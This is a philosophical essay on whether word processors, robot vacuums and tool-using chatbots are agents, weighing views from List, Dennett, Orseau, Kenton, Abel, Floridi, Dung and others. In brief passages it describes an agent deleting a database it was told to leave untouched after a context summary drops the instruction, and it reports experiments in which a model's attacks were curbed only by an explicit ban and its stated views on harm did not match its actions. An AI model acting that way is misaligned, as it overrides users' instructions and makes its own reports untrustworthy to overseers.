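In an ordinary chat, the complaint is accurate. Between messages the network does no processing for that conversation, so it can't follow up if the user stops replying. But List's conditions require a capacity to act on beliefs and goals, not constant activity or the ability to start itself. The Roomba 980 sits on its charger until its owner or a schedule starts it, which does not affect how it navigates the house afterwards. A programmer could start a chatbot in the same way, with a timer that sends it "check the inbox" every morning.

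The complaint also conflates two ways a chatbot may depend on people. It may need somebody to start it, or to tell it what to do at every step. A tool loop removes only the need for step-by-step instructions. If a system works for six hours on "move this program to the new database", a person has typed one sentence and the model may have issued hundreds of commands, mostly in response to the results of earlier ones.

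Long runs make it harder to say where the goal is stored. To make room in the context window, the software may replace old text with a summary. Suppose the programmer wrote at the start that the old database must stay untouched, and the summary leaves this out. The model may later delete it to free up space. The weights and the character would be the same, but the system would no longer be guided by everything she asked for. In the experiments on Claude Mythos 5, adding an explicit ban on attacking to such a summary prevented most of the attacks. On a long task, the motivation therefore depends on the software that maintains the record as well as on the model. This favours counting the product, rather than the network, as the agent.

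### Voyager in Minecraft

Voyager is a language-model system that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world, gather materials and build things. It proposes tasks for itself, writes short programs to carry them out, revises the programs that fail and saves the ones that work.

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argued in 2025 that Voyager has "functional" free will, meaning that an observer has to assume it has free will to understand and predict its behaviour. He draws on Dennett's intentional stance and on List's theory that free will requires intentional agency, genuine alternatives and control over one's actions. His paper, *Artificial intelligence and free will*, was published in *AI and Ethics*, and its abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*.

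He argues that the only viable explanation of Voyager's behaviour involves goals, alternatives, and intentions that guide what it does. He does not conclude that Voyager is conscious, or that its intentions alter physical chains of cause and effect. He regards free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

Only the condition of intentional agency is relevant to whether Voyager is an agent, and there is a good case that Voyager meets it. Its programs succeed or fail in a world it did not create, the results change what it tries next, and it works towards tasks that nobody assigned individually. It also extends its abilities by saving programs, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require an agent to extend what it can do.

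"Only viable" is too strong, however, because an engineer could explain any particular move by going through the prompts, the saved programs and the network's calculations. The explanation in terms of goals is still better, because the engineer's would be extremely long and would leave out what different routes to the same pickaxe have in common. List himself requires only good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent with choice and control.

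Martela's other example, a fictional assassin drone called Spitenik, adds little evidence because its behaviour is made up. Martela says his conclusions apply broadly to current agents built on language models, but in his abstract he attributes their abilities to the combination of a language model with units for memory, planning and execution. His argument therefore supports the agency of whole systems like Voyager, not of a language model alone.

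### A word processor with an assistant inside

Some word processors now contain an assistant, built on a language model, that can make several edits to carry out one request. Suppose a user asks it to fit a three-page letter on one page. The assistant could read the letter, cut a repeated paragraph, check the length, move a table to a separate enclosure and check again. While it is working, there is a state that specifies how the letter should be, which an ordinary word processor lacks. There is also feedback after each edit.

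A word processor that contains an agent is not necessarily an agent itself. A taxi does not become an agent when a driver gets in, although the driver then controls everything it does. But a company acts through its employees and may still be an agent. The difference is whether the whole has its own goals and beliefs that organise the parts. For example, a company's departments can act on a policy that none of its employees would have chosen.

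A word processor with an assistant is more like the taxi. The layout calculation gives the assistant information about the page, and the editing commands let it change the text, but neither shares its goal of producing a one-page letter. Autocorrection still applies its own list, so if the assistant deliberately writes "hte" in a sentence about common typing errors, autocorrection may change it to "the", and the assistant will have to change it back. If the user switches the assistant off, the rest of the program works as before.

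If the assistant is an agent, the word processor is therefore better described as containing an agent than as having become one. Even "containing" can be misleading, because the language model may run on a remote computer that also serves other programs. In that case, the word processor supplies the document and the editing commands, but most of the processing that selects the edits happens on the remote computer.

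A designer could integrate the assistant more closely with the rest of the word processor. If the user's instruction to keep the letter to one page governed the layout, the spelling correction and the assistant, and each adjusted when another fell short, the goal would belong to the program as a whole. The case for calling the word processor itself an agent would then be much stronger.

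## Is agency a fact about a system or a way of describing it?

Suppose a program keeps a letter to one page. An engineer could account for every edit by listing the instructions the computer carries out, without mentioning a goal. A user who thinks the program "wants" the letter to fit on one page will predict the same edits with far less work. Perhaps "agent" is only a name for systems that are easier to predict by assuming they have goals. If so, nobody needs to look inside a chatbot or a vacuum cleaner to find out whether it is an agent.

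### Dennett's criterion

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one expects it to work as its designers intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act on those beliefs and desires.

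Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts it well, and that there is no further fact to discover. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes an earlier version of this view, which calls such a system a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". List quotes a later version, which requires the system to be "usefully and voluminously predictable" from this stance. A desire we attribute to a system should lead to many predictions about different situations ("voluminously") and add something to what we could have predicted without it ("usefully").

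In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung uses a pocket calculator to show when attributing a goal to a system adds nothing to our predictions. One could say that the calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, and so predict that it will show 391 if somebody enters 17 × 23. But anyone who knows that it is a working calculator already expects 391. The goal would be informative if the calculator did other things to get answers right, such as dimming its display to save a failing battery. It doesn't, and Dung notes that there is no state that it continuously seeks out or maintains.

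Dung thinks that we sometimes understand a chess program better by attributing to it the goal of capturing the opponent's queen, because this goal can explain moves by several different pieces. *AI Wellbeing* makes a similar point about a character in a simulated town who organised a Valentine's Day party. Unless we attribute to the character the goal of holding a party, we have little to connect its conversations that day or explain why the party came about.

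Dung also holds that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex foundation model (a model before its training as an assistant) is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. This seems inconsistent with what he says about calculators. Like a calculator, such a model does nothing beyond producing its output to make that output accurate, so if the calculator has no goal, it is hard to see why the model has one.

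Dung argues that agency, on Dennett's criterion, does not depend on the observer, because the patterns that make a goal useful for prediction are in the behaviour whether or not anybody notices them. But with language models these patterns can be short-lived. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds that the intentional stance is often helpful for these models but sometimes much harder to apply to them than to people or animals. A change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and the model may take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A belief that explains everything a chatbot writes in one conversation may therefore predict little about what it writes in the next.

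### List's more realist version

List uses Dennett's method but does not accept that predictive success is what makes something an agent. He compares predictive success to a driving licence, which is evidence that somebody can drive but is not the ability itself. If beliefs and goals explain what a system does, List takes this as evidence that the system really has them, just as physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move.

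The two views differ on systems that behave alike but work differently. A hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner has no map and no target, only an enormous table that lists a movement for every possible history of sensor readings. No real computer could store the table, but this robot would always move exactly as a Roomba 980 would. By Dennett's criterion, either both robots are agents or neither is. On List's view, the behaviour would be equally good evidence of a goal in both cases, but the robot with the table would not have one.

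Real systems can mislead observers too. People who watched the original Roomba attributed its movements to intricate plans, but its inventor knew it had none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues that the intentional stance implies nothing about what a system is really like. On this view, claims that an AI system has real beliefs need independent support.

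This is a fair warning about casual descriptions, but a good explanation can show more. Suppose that by assuming the Roomba 980 has the goal of covering the floor, we can predict what it will do after an interruption, in a new house, and with a door closed, and that no simpler explanation works as well. This would be some evidence that the robot has that goal, and an engineer could then look for the goal in its memory. Researchers did something similar when they altered a network's record of an Othello board and the network's moves changed to match.

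List discusses three reasons for doubting that AI systems have beliefs. One is that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts. Another is that it may be a "stochastic parrot", which produces text that fits its input statistically. He replies to both that tracking the world may help a model predict text, an argument Goldstein and Levinstein also make. Beliefs could therefore arise as a by-product of training, and whether they have is largely an empirical question. This reply answers the parrot objection better than the one about inconsistency. It shows that a model could have beliefs, but if a model contradicts itself whenever the wording changes, there is still little evidence that it does.

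Talk of beliefs may still be a useful fiction about what is really just an algorithm. List replies that a true description at one level doesn't rule out another. A computer can be described as a physical system with electricity flowing through it, but software engineers also need to describe the software it runs. People are biophysical systems, but political scientists can't explain a vote by listing which neurons fired. List argues that the human sciences would have to change how they explain things entirely if they gave up beliefs, desires and choices.

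We can test whether a high-level description picks out a real cause. List counts a state as the difference-making cause of an action if the system would not have acted without that state, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. Suppose the Roomba 980 leaves its charger because its record shows that the hall is uncovered. If the record had shown the hall as covered, the robot would have stayed where it was. If the record had been the same but the voltages in the robot's chips slightly different, it would still have set out. So the state of the record makes the difference, rather than the exact pattern of voltages, regardless of who is watching the robot.

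### Orseau and colleagues: which model predicts better?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between Dennett's physical and intentional stances into a calculation. An observer records what a system does and compares two models of it. The device model treats the system as a rule that assigns outputs to inputs. The agent model assumes that the system has a goal and usually takes the best available step towards it. Because the observer does not know the rule or the goal, each model averages over many possible ones.

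Let *b* be the behaviour, *G*(*b*) the probability that the agent model assigns to it, and *R*(*b*) the probability that the device model assigns to it. If the observer starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | *b*) = *G*(*b*) / (*G*(*b*) + *R*(*b*))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot takes the shortest route to its charger in eight moves, each in one of four directions. In the agent model, there are four equally likely destinations, and an agent makes the best move 90% of the time. If only one move is best at each step, and the other destinations make the route too unlikely to add much to *G*(*b*), then *G*(*b*) is about 1/4 × 0.9⁸, or 0.108. In the device model, the robot responds to each situation in a regular way, but its responses can be predicted only from its past behaviour. If the robot never meets the same situation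 twice, each move has a probability of 1/4, so *R*(*b*) is (1/4)⁸, or about 0.000015. The probability that the robot is an agent is then 0.108/(0.108 + 0.000015), which is more than 0.999.

If the robot instead circled the edge of the room, it would keep meeting the same few situations. The device model would soon predict its moves, and no destination would explain them.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a simulated object in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent model's possible goals were the four balloons. The device model's rules used only what was directly in front of the object and the direction of its last move. The scores below are −ln of the probability each model assigned to the object's moves, so lower is better.

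| Behaviour | Device model | Agent model | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, but only slightly |

When the object went straight to a balloon, the scores differed by 6.85, so its moves were about *e*^6.85, or 940, times as probable under the agent model as under the device model. The probability that the object was an agent was again about 0.999.

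The original Roomba often behaved like the object that followed walls, while a Roomba 980 returning to its charger is more like the object heading for a balloon. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because "heat when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. They also discuss a network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Describing the network as a device would require a huge list of weights, but it is easy to say that it wants to win.

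A chatbot would probably count as an agent for the same reason. But this depends partly on how complicated its mechanism is, and a complicated mechanism need not contain a goal. Orseau and colleagues accept that the intentional stance may suit a system very well even if the system only reacts to its input. Their method measures how well a goal summarises behaviour, while a representation-based definition also requires an inner state that sets the goal.

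The result also depends on the observer's models. In another trial, the object headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. An agent model that allowed for changes of goal scored 30.30, far better than the device model's 64.49. An agent model that assumed a single goal scored 92.14, so an observer who used it would have concluded that the object was a device. An observer who included "stay next to a wall" as a possible goal might also find that the wall-following object looked more like an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

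### Kenton and colleagues: what if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues object that a method like this considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake their rock in the pipe for an agent. They also point out that if a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too simple for a goal to summarise any further. Their own test, whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects, avoids both problems.

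In the mouse and cheese example, let *p* be the probability that the mouse goes the way it chose, and *q* the probability that the cheese is on the right. Choosing to go right gets the cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so it is the better choice if *p* and *q* are both above 0.5 or both below it. A mouse that passes the test learns to switch its choice when an experimenter moves either number across 0.5.

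Further experiments show that the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese. It should stop responding to changes in *q* if its choice no longer affects where it ends up, and to changes in *p* if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

We could run a similar experiment on each of the three devices. The result depends on whether we test the device alone or include the people or the training process that produced it.

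| Device | What changes | The device alone | The device and the process that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processor | English speakers start to write "youve", so autocorrection adds a mistake | Goes on changing it to "you've" | Would adapt: the developers would have left this entry off the list |
| Roomba 980 | The fan blows dust out | Goes on covering the floor | Would adapt: the engineers would have designed the fan or the program differently |
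| Chatbot with tools | The "save" command deletes files and the "delete" command saves them | Uses the wrong command at first, but may switch once it sees the result | Would adapt: training would have taught the model to use the commands the other way round |

Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as an agent depends on what one includes in it. They say that in general a policy learned by reinforcement learning is not an agent once it has stopped changing, although the whole training process is. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

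But including the creation process makes the test very easy to pass. If people's legs bent the other way, furniture makers would have designed chairs differently, so a chair together with its makers would adapt. This shows that the process includes an agent, but not that the chair is one. When we ask whether a vacuum cleaner is an agent, we usually mean the machine itself, so the version of the test that leaves out the designers is more useful.

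The chatbot does better on that version of the test than the general verdict on fixed policies suggests. Kenton and colleagues think that people pass the test partly because it is easy to tell them that their actions have different consequences. This is also easy with a chatbot. If the developer adds a sentence saying that the two commands have swapped places, the chatbot can use the right one immediately. Whether this counts as a change of policy depends, as before, on whether the chatbot's rule includes what is in its context window.

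*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test that does not consider how a machine was created. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent cannot see the full state of its surroundings. The test is whether one can consistently interpret a machine's inner states as beliefs in such a problem, which makes it closer to a representation-based definition. But a consistent interpretation need not match the machine's real surroundings. For example, a machine with no outputs cannot influence the world, yet it can have a consistent interpretation in which it does.

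### Abel and colleagues: is agency relative to a frame?

Whether something is judged to be an agent can also depend on how much detail a model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a reinforcement-learning system with two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses actions using those estimates. A detailed model of the system contains two agents, but a coarser one has only one. Similarly, if an experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model of the mouse, the mouse will seem to want to be in the right-hand square for its own sake.

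Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is always relative to a reference frame. Their argument has four steps.

1. A system has agency if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal.
2. Whether it meets these conditions depends on where we draw the boundary, which variables we use to look for the source of an action, which goals we count as meaningful, and which changes we count as adaptation.
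3. These choices are arbitrary.
4. Whether a system has agency therefore depends on a set of arbitrary choices, which together make up a reference frame.

The boundary is the weakest part of the second step. Abel and colleagues use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or not. But this choice only determines which thing we are asking about. A dog weighs more with its collar on, yet its weight is not a matter of interpretation. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may be a special case, and say their argument doesn't depend on it alone.

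Abel and colleagues have a better case about goals. One result they cite is that any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, because every action is then equally good. Behaviour alone therefore never determines a single goal. But a representation-based definition doesn't rely on behaviour alone. An engineer can change the value that seems to store a robot's target and see whether the robot goes somewhere else. Abel and colleagues could reply that preferring goals with an inner cause is itself a choice of frame. It is, but it isn't arbitrary for anyone who accepts List's definition, because they have a reason for it.

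The third step is therefore doubtful. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that one might prefer the frame that predicts or explains the most. If such a principle selects one frame, or several that give the same result, agency may depend on a frame without being a matter of taste. Speed is also relative to a frame, but drivers can't choose which frame is used to enforce a speed limit.

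The last step is also stronger than the others justify. Some of the supporting claims are only about "many" systems, or only say that two plausible frames disagree in some cases. All plausible frames could still agree about other systems. For example, it would be hard to find a sensible frame on which a healthy adult is not an agent, or one on which a brick is. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a precise definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

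Their argument works better for borderline machines. Two people could agree about every detail of how a Roomba 980 works and still disagree about whether correcting its map counts as adaptation. Once they agree on what "adaptation" means, though, whether the Roomba adapts depends on how it works.

### Cappelen and Dever: from answers to a whole mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think that we can find out whether a chatbot is an agent by using it. When we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, we can observe that it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows something about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They add that answering a question is an action, that actions come from intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a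 full cognitive agent on a par with humans, though they leave consciousness aside.

They do not think we need to look inside a model to attribute beliefs to it, since we attribute beliefs to each other without examining anybody's neurons. They also reject the argument that a chatbot is "just" autocomplete. A van Gogh painting is pigment in oil, but that doesn't mean it is nothing more.

One objection is that chatbots make absurd mistakes. An early version of ChatGPT said that a man had walked across the English Channel in 1975. When asked whether this was possible, it explained that this was impossible. Cappelen and Dever reply that people contradict themselves too, and that small children talk a lot of nonsense but still have minds. This seems right, since mistakes may show what a system is bad at without showing that it has no beliefs.

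The pocket calculator is a more serious problem for the argument that anything that reliably answers questions has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals. By that reasoning a calculator should have them too, since it reliably answers questions about arithmetic. If we say that it doesn't really answer questions, then answering must involve more than producing the right reply, and we can't simply observe that ChatGPT does it. Otherwise, we have to accept that a thing can answer questions without having goals.

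Cappelen and Dever argue that people mean what they say about chatbots. People who call a refrigerator angry will take it back when challenged, but people who say that ChatGPT gave directions from Heathrow will insist that it did. However, people will also insist that a calculator gave the answer 391. Their insistence shows that they aren't exaggerating, but it doesn't show how much they mean by "gave".

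They could reply that ChatGPT also makes plans, tells jokes and corrects itself, and that together these abilities are much better evidence of a mind than the ability to do sums. That is a good reply, and Bennett's unity condition supports it. But the argument depends on how a wide range of behaviour fits together, which a user can't observe in a single answer. The argument is also more convincing for beliefs than for goals, since Claude Mythos 5's answers about harm were a poor guide to what it did.

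### Mallory: conversation as make-believe

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023, *Ergo*) argues that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning. On most theories of language, words have meaning because speakers intend to communicate something, follow conventions, or stand in the right causal relation to what they talk about. Mallory thinks the chatbots of the time did none of these things. Yet people talk to them and learn from them, and most users are not deluded. The best explanation, he argues, is that users engage in a kind of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character and its text is a prop.

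Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. The secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him build it but still asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum saw this as evidence of delusion. Mallory points out that if she had thought the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. She was more like someone who cries at a play and would rather not have a colleague watching.

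Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. If somebody says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine a boot and learn where the town is. Mallory thinks we use calculators this way. We treat the marks on the display as an answer, although the calculator doesn't know what numbers are. We can trust the result because the marks reliably match the correct sum.

Cappelen and Dever reply that people don't think they are pretending when they use chatbots, and that the supposed game has none of the freedom of a real one. Children who use sticks as swords can decide what it means when a stick breaks, but nobody decides what it means when a chatbot writes that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Mallory could answer that this lack of freedom is to be expected in a game whose purpose is to get information. For example, imagining Italy as a boot helps someone find Crotone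 only if the boot keeps Italy's shape.

Chatbots that act are harder for him to explain. The tea at a children's pretend tea party exists only in the game, but a chatbot that edits a program until it passes a test really changes the program. The fact that we may be imagining a helpful assistant doesn't explain why the edits succeed, or why the chatbot tries something else when one fails. Something in the system must direct it towards a working program, whether or not the user is playing a game.

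One of Mallory's own comparisons suggests the same. He says that a chatbot's skill with language is fictional, like Sherlock Holmes's intelligence, and that it depends on the language model and its training data, as Holmes's intelligence depended on what Arthur Conan Doyle knew. Conan Doyle really did know about crime and English geography, so if the comparison holds, the language model may also have real representations behind the fictional character.

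Mallory leaves room for this because he limits his theory to the chatbots that existed in 2023 and distinguishes whether a chatbot's text has meaning from whether the network has representations. A parrot that says "good morning" may mean nothing by it but still know where its food is and want some.

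## Are representation, feedback and motivation the right tests?

A parrot will die if it goes without food for too long. Nothing quite like this is true of a word processor, a vacuum cleaner or a chatbot. Some philosophers think a definition of agency should include this difference, which the three tests leave out. Others think the tests are already too strict, because a bacterium seems to act without representing anything.

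Part of the disagreement is about words. In the symposium report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) notes that AI researchers often call systems agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, and that this use is in tension with the philosophical meanings of the term. But even philosophers who don't require consciousness or responsibility for agency disagree about what it does require.

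### Systems that maintain themselves

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, proposed three quite different conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** some things are good or bad for the system because of what it needs in order to continue.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of what it does, because it regulates its own exchanges with its environment.

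A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes its own parts, including the membrane around it. Sugar is good for it because sugar keeps the metabolism going, and a poison that breaks down the membrane is bad for it, whatever anybody else thinks. It changes its own situation by swimming to where there is more sugar. If a current carried it there instead, it would benefit just as much without having done anything. The definition is not limited to living things, so it leaves open whether a machine could be an agent.

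Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply these conditions to ChatGPT. They accept that ChatGPT is hard to exclude if agency means drawing inferences from representations of the world. A chatbot can infer that someone going out in the rain needs an umbrella, even if it has to tell that person to fetch one. They therefore disagree with List mainly about the definition of agency.

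They argue that ChatGPT is not an individual in the required sense, because people build and maintain it and its own activity does nothing to keep it in existence. They also find it hard to say what the individual would be. The network only transforms whatever text comes in, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is processing.

In their view, ChatGPT also has no norms of its own. It is not at risk if it fails, and the measure of error used to train it came from outside. They see a sign of this in the fact that a language model can often find mistakes in its answer when asked, but does not identify them until then.

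They think ChatGPT partly meets the asymmetry condition. A prompt triggers it, and it produces text much as a ball rolls downhill. But each word it writes becomes part of its next input, and when it has memory and tools, they liken it to a ball that can reshape the slope as it rolls.

"Transforming Agency: On the Mode of Existence of Large Language Models" concludes that language models are not autonomous agents, and calls ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". ChatGPT lets people converse with a vast body of writing, but has no purposes of its own. Its text still has a purposeful structure, because the people who wrote the training text had purposes.

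Tool loops weaken some of these premises. An error message shows a chatbot its mistake without anyone asking about it, and the record of its earlier steps gives it something like the internal state that Barandiaran and Almendros found missing. This mainly helps chatbots meet the asymmetry condition, but repairing programs does nothing to sustain a chatbot, and it will not fall apart if it repairs none.

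A chatbot would come closer to being an agent if it had to earn money for its own computing and stopped running when the money ran out. Some outcomes would then be good or bad for its continued operation. But its weights would survive on a disk, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down.

The Roomba 980's return to its charger looks a little like a bacterium's search for sugar, but a flat battery leaves the robot intact, and the robot can't replace its own worn brushes. It does well only on asymmetry, because it moves itself around the house. The word processor fails all three conditions. On this account, none of the three devices is an agent, although a bacterium is.

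The account explains why sugar matters to a bacterium in a way that a covered floor doesn't matter to a Roomba. It is less clear that anything has to matter to a system in this way for it to act. Imagine a mechanical fox that stalks and catches rabbits but neither eats them nor repairs itself. To predict where the fox will go next, we would need to know that it is trying to catch a rabbit and where it represents the rabbit as being, but not who made its parts.

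People also act against their own survival, as hunger strikers do. Barandiaran and Almendros can account for this because they think norms can come from habits as well as from metabolism. A philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is maintaining an identity as a philosopher, and such habits sustain themselves through use.

However, this also makes it easier for a chatbot to come close to meeting the conditions. In Beckmann and Butlin's experiments, a chatbot's character returned at each turn partly because the network retrieved its own earlier activity. To that extent, the character sustained itself. The resemblance is slight, since the character first came from training and the network would keep working if another character replaced it.

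### Goals that somebody else programmed

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also start with the example of a bacterium. They take three criteria for basic agency from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders: interactivity (perceiving and responding to an environment), autonomy (acting without constant outside direction) and adaptability (changing behaviour through experience). They think current AI systems lack even basic agency, because these systems pursue objectives that people programmed in advance and, unlike a bacterium, cannot adapt to new situations.

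But the Roomba 980 seems to meet the three criteria, since it senses the room, works without supervision and corrects its map. Formosa and colleagues grant a self-driving car a basic "machine autonomy" that a remote-controlled car lacks. They must therefore exclude the Roomba because they also require an agent to direct itself towards its own goals. This requirement has the same problem as Popa's argument, since a bacterium did not choose to prefer sugar either.

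They claim that language models cannot learn from experience as it happens. This is true of the weights, but a chatbot can still change how it responds during a conversation. If they think this change is too shallow to count, they need to say how deep an adaptation must be, since a bacterium's adaptations are not very deep either.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi thinks that AI systems are agents. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's summary of a lecture he gave, describes them as solving problems and having serious consequences "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". People used to assume that acting intelligently required intelligence, and he argues that AI has separated the two.

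In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi gives the example of a language model that could not name "Laura's mother's only daughter". He recognises that developers tend to fix such errors, so the errors are weak evidence of a permanent limitation. He also thinks the comparison with a "stochastic parrot" is only partly right, because parrots are intelligent and language models restructure what they have learned into new texts. Barandiaran and Almendros reverse his description, arguing that language models are better understood as a collective human intelligence, stored in text, without agency.

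Whether Floridi's view conflicts with a representation-based definition depends on what he means by "intention". A chatbot could have representations and goals in List's thin sense without understanding anything as a person does. But if it had no inner states that specify how things should be, List would not call it an agent.

Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad. Floridi and Sanders first describe an agent as a system within an environment that starts a change in it, produces an effect on it or exerts power over it. They accept that, on this description, there is no difference between a person and an earthquake. Van Lier replies that we already have the words "cause" and "force" for what people and earthquakes have in common. A word processor would also be an agent on Floridi and Sanders's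 first description, since it changes documents.

The criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability are stricter, and they exclude the earthquake because it doesn't learn from experience. They do less well with a word processor, which could meet all three on a generous reading. It responds to keystrokes, which is a kind of interactivity. It may save the document every ten minutes without being told to, which is a little autonomy. When a user rejects a correction, it may add an exception and stop making that correction, which is adaptability.

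The three seem unconnected. The automatic saving and the spelling exceptions don't serve a common goal that the program pursues. This is a good reason to keep motivation as a separate test, because without it a definition can count a collection of unrelated features as an agent.

Van Lier wants to call something an agent only if things can be "up to" it. She suggests that a language model and its user write a text together, with the user supplying the prompt and judging the result, so the agent is the pair. This was a fair description of most chatbots in 2023, but it fits less well when a model runs tools in a long loop.

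Van Lier's example of a "self-driving laboratory" shows how hard it is to decide what is up to a machine. An AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments and has a robot carry them out, all within a narrow range of equipment and methods. She leaves open whether this is acting autonomously or a higher level of automation. The Roomba 980 raises the same question. Nobody tells it which way to turn, but its makers decided in advance how it would choose.

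### Acting without representing

Floridi's critics mostly think he leaves out something important, but there is also a serious case for leaving out representation. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong describes how philosophers used to think that action required reasons and that reasons required language. Some now accept "primitive agency", an idea Wong takes from the philosopher Tyler Burge, which need not involve reason or a mind.

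The bacterium *E. coli* shows how little a primitive agent might need. It swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. If the concentration of sugar has been rising over the last few seconds, it tumbles less often, so its runs towards the sugar last longer. It only has to compare the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago, without a map of the sugar or any way to aim at it.

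To make the comparison, though, the bacterium needs some chemical trace of the recent past. One could call this trace a representation. It stands for an earlier concentration, affects what the bacterium does and can mislead it, since some substances attract bacteria without feeding them. Bennett would probably not be persuaded, because one simple mechanism explains all of this behavior. Anyone who defines agency by representation therefore has to exclude this bacterium or accept a standard for representation so low that the thermostat may also meet it.

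If agency needs no representation, the original Roomba becomes a much better candidate. It has no map, but it senses obstacles, frees itself when stuck and covers most of the floor. Some other criterion must then exclude the word processor. One possibility, which Wong reports from physiology, is the distinction between actions and reflexes. An action is flexible, goal-directed behaviour by the whole organism, while a reflex is inflexible. A word processor's responses are mostly like reflexes, because the same key produces the same letter whatever else is going on. The original Roomba is harder to place, because its response to a bump depends on how confined the space seems to be, but each of its behaviours is quite rigid.

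Barandiaran and colleagues would exclude the word processor because it does not maintain itself. Both accounts therefore replace the representation test, one with flexible pursuit of a goal and the other with self-maintenance. Flexibility is the more useful replacement for these three devices because it distinguishes between them, whereas self-maintenance excludes all three.

Wong distinguishes a "behavioural" approach to agency, based on whether a system looks as if it is acting, from an "architectural" one, based on what structure makes action possible. This distinction gives a reason to keep representation as a test: an observer can see flexible behaviour, and a representation is one explanation of how a system manages it. The Roomba 980 can take another route when a door closes because it has a map, whereas a bacterium cannot plan a detour around a wall, partly because it has no map.

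### Dung's five dimensions

Dung thinks that no single property does everything that people want from the notion of agency. He gives each system a profile on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** the system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to keep them when something interferes. At a higher level, it calculates what its possible actions would lead to and how valuable the results would be, instead of relying on learned habits.
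- **Autonomy:** the system can set itself in motion. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- **Efficacy:** its goal-directed behaviour changes the world without somebody else's help.
- **Planning:** it makes decisions that depend on each other over time, and it has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others.
- **Intentionality:** it acts for reasons. Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and to endorse or revise them, is enough for this, though Dung leaves open whether there are other ways.

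On this account, a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all. Dung imagines a robot that picks every movement at random. It may start by itself and knock things over, but its independent movements serve no goal.

Dung discusses ChatGPT, though not the other two devices. Applying his criteria to all three gives roughly the following profiles.

| Dimension | Word processor | Roomba 980 | Chatbot with tools |
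|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None, or almost none | Minimal: keeps working towards a covered floor | At least minimal: tries another edit when one fails |
| Autonomy | None: waits for its user | Some: can start on a schedule and recharge itself, but learns little | Low: waits for a prompt, though it has learned most of what it does |
| Efficacy | None: it has no goal to carry out | Fairly high: moves and cleans without help | Low to moderate: changes files, often under supervision |
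| Planning | None | Little or none: its makers programmed how it plans | Some, if its training rewarded whole tasks |
| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed: it can discuss its reasons, but they may not be what guides it |

A chatbot without tools would do worse on efficacy. Dung says a language model that only produces text lacks even minimal efficacy, because a person has to act on what it writes. He also accepts that somebody with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has diminished agency because of low efficacy, though they remain an agent and do well on every other dimension.

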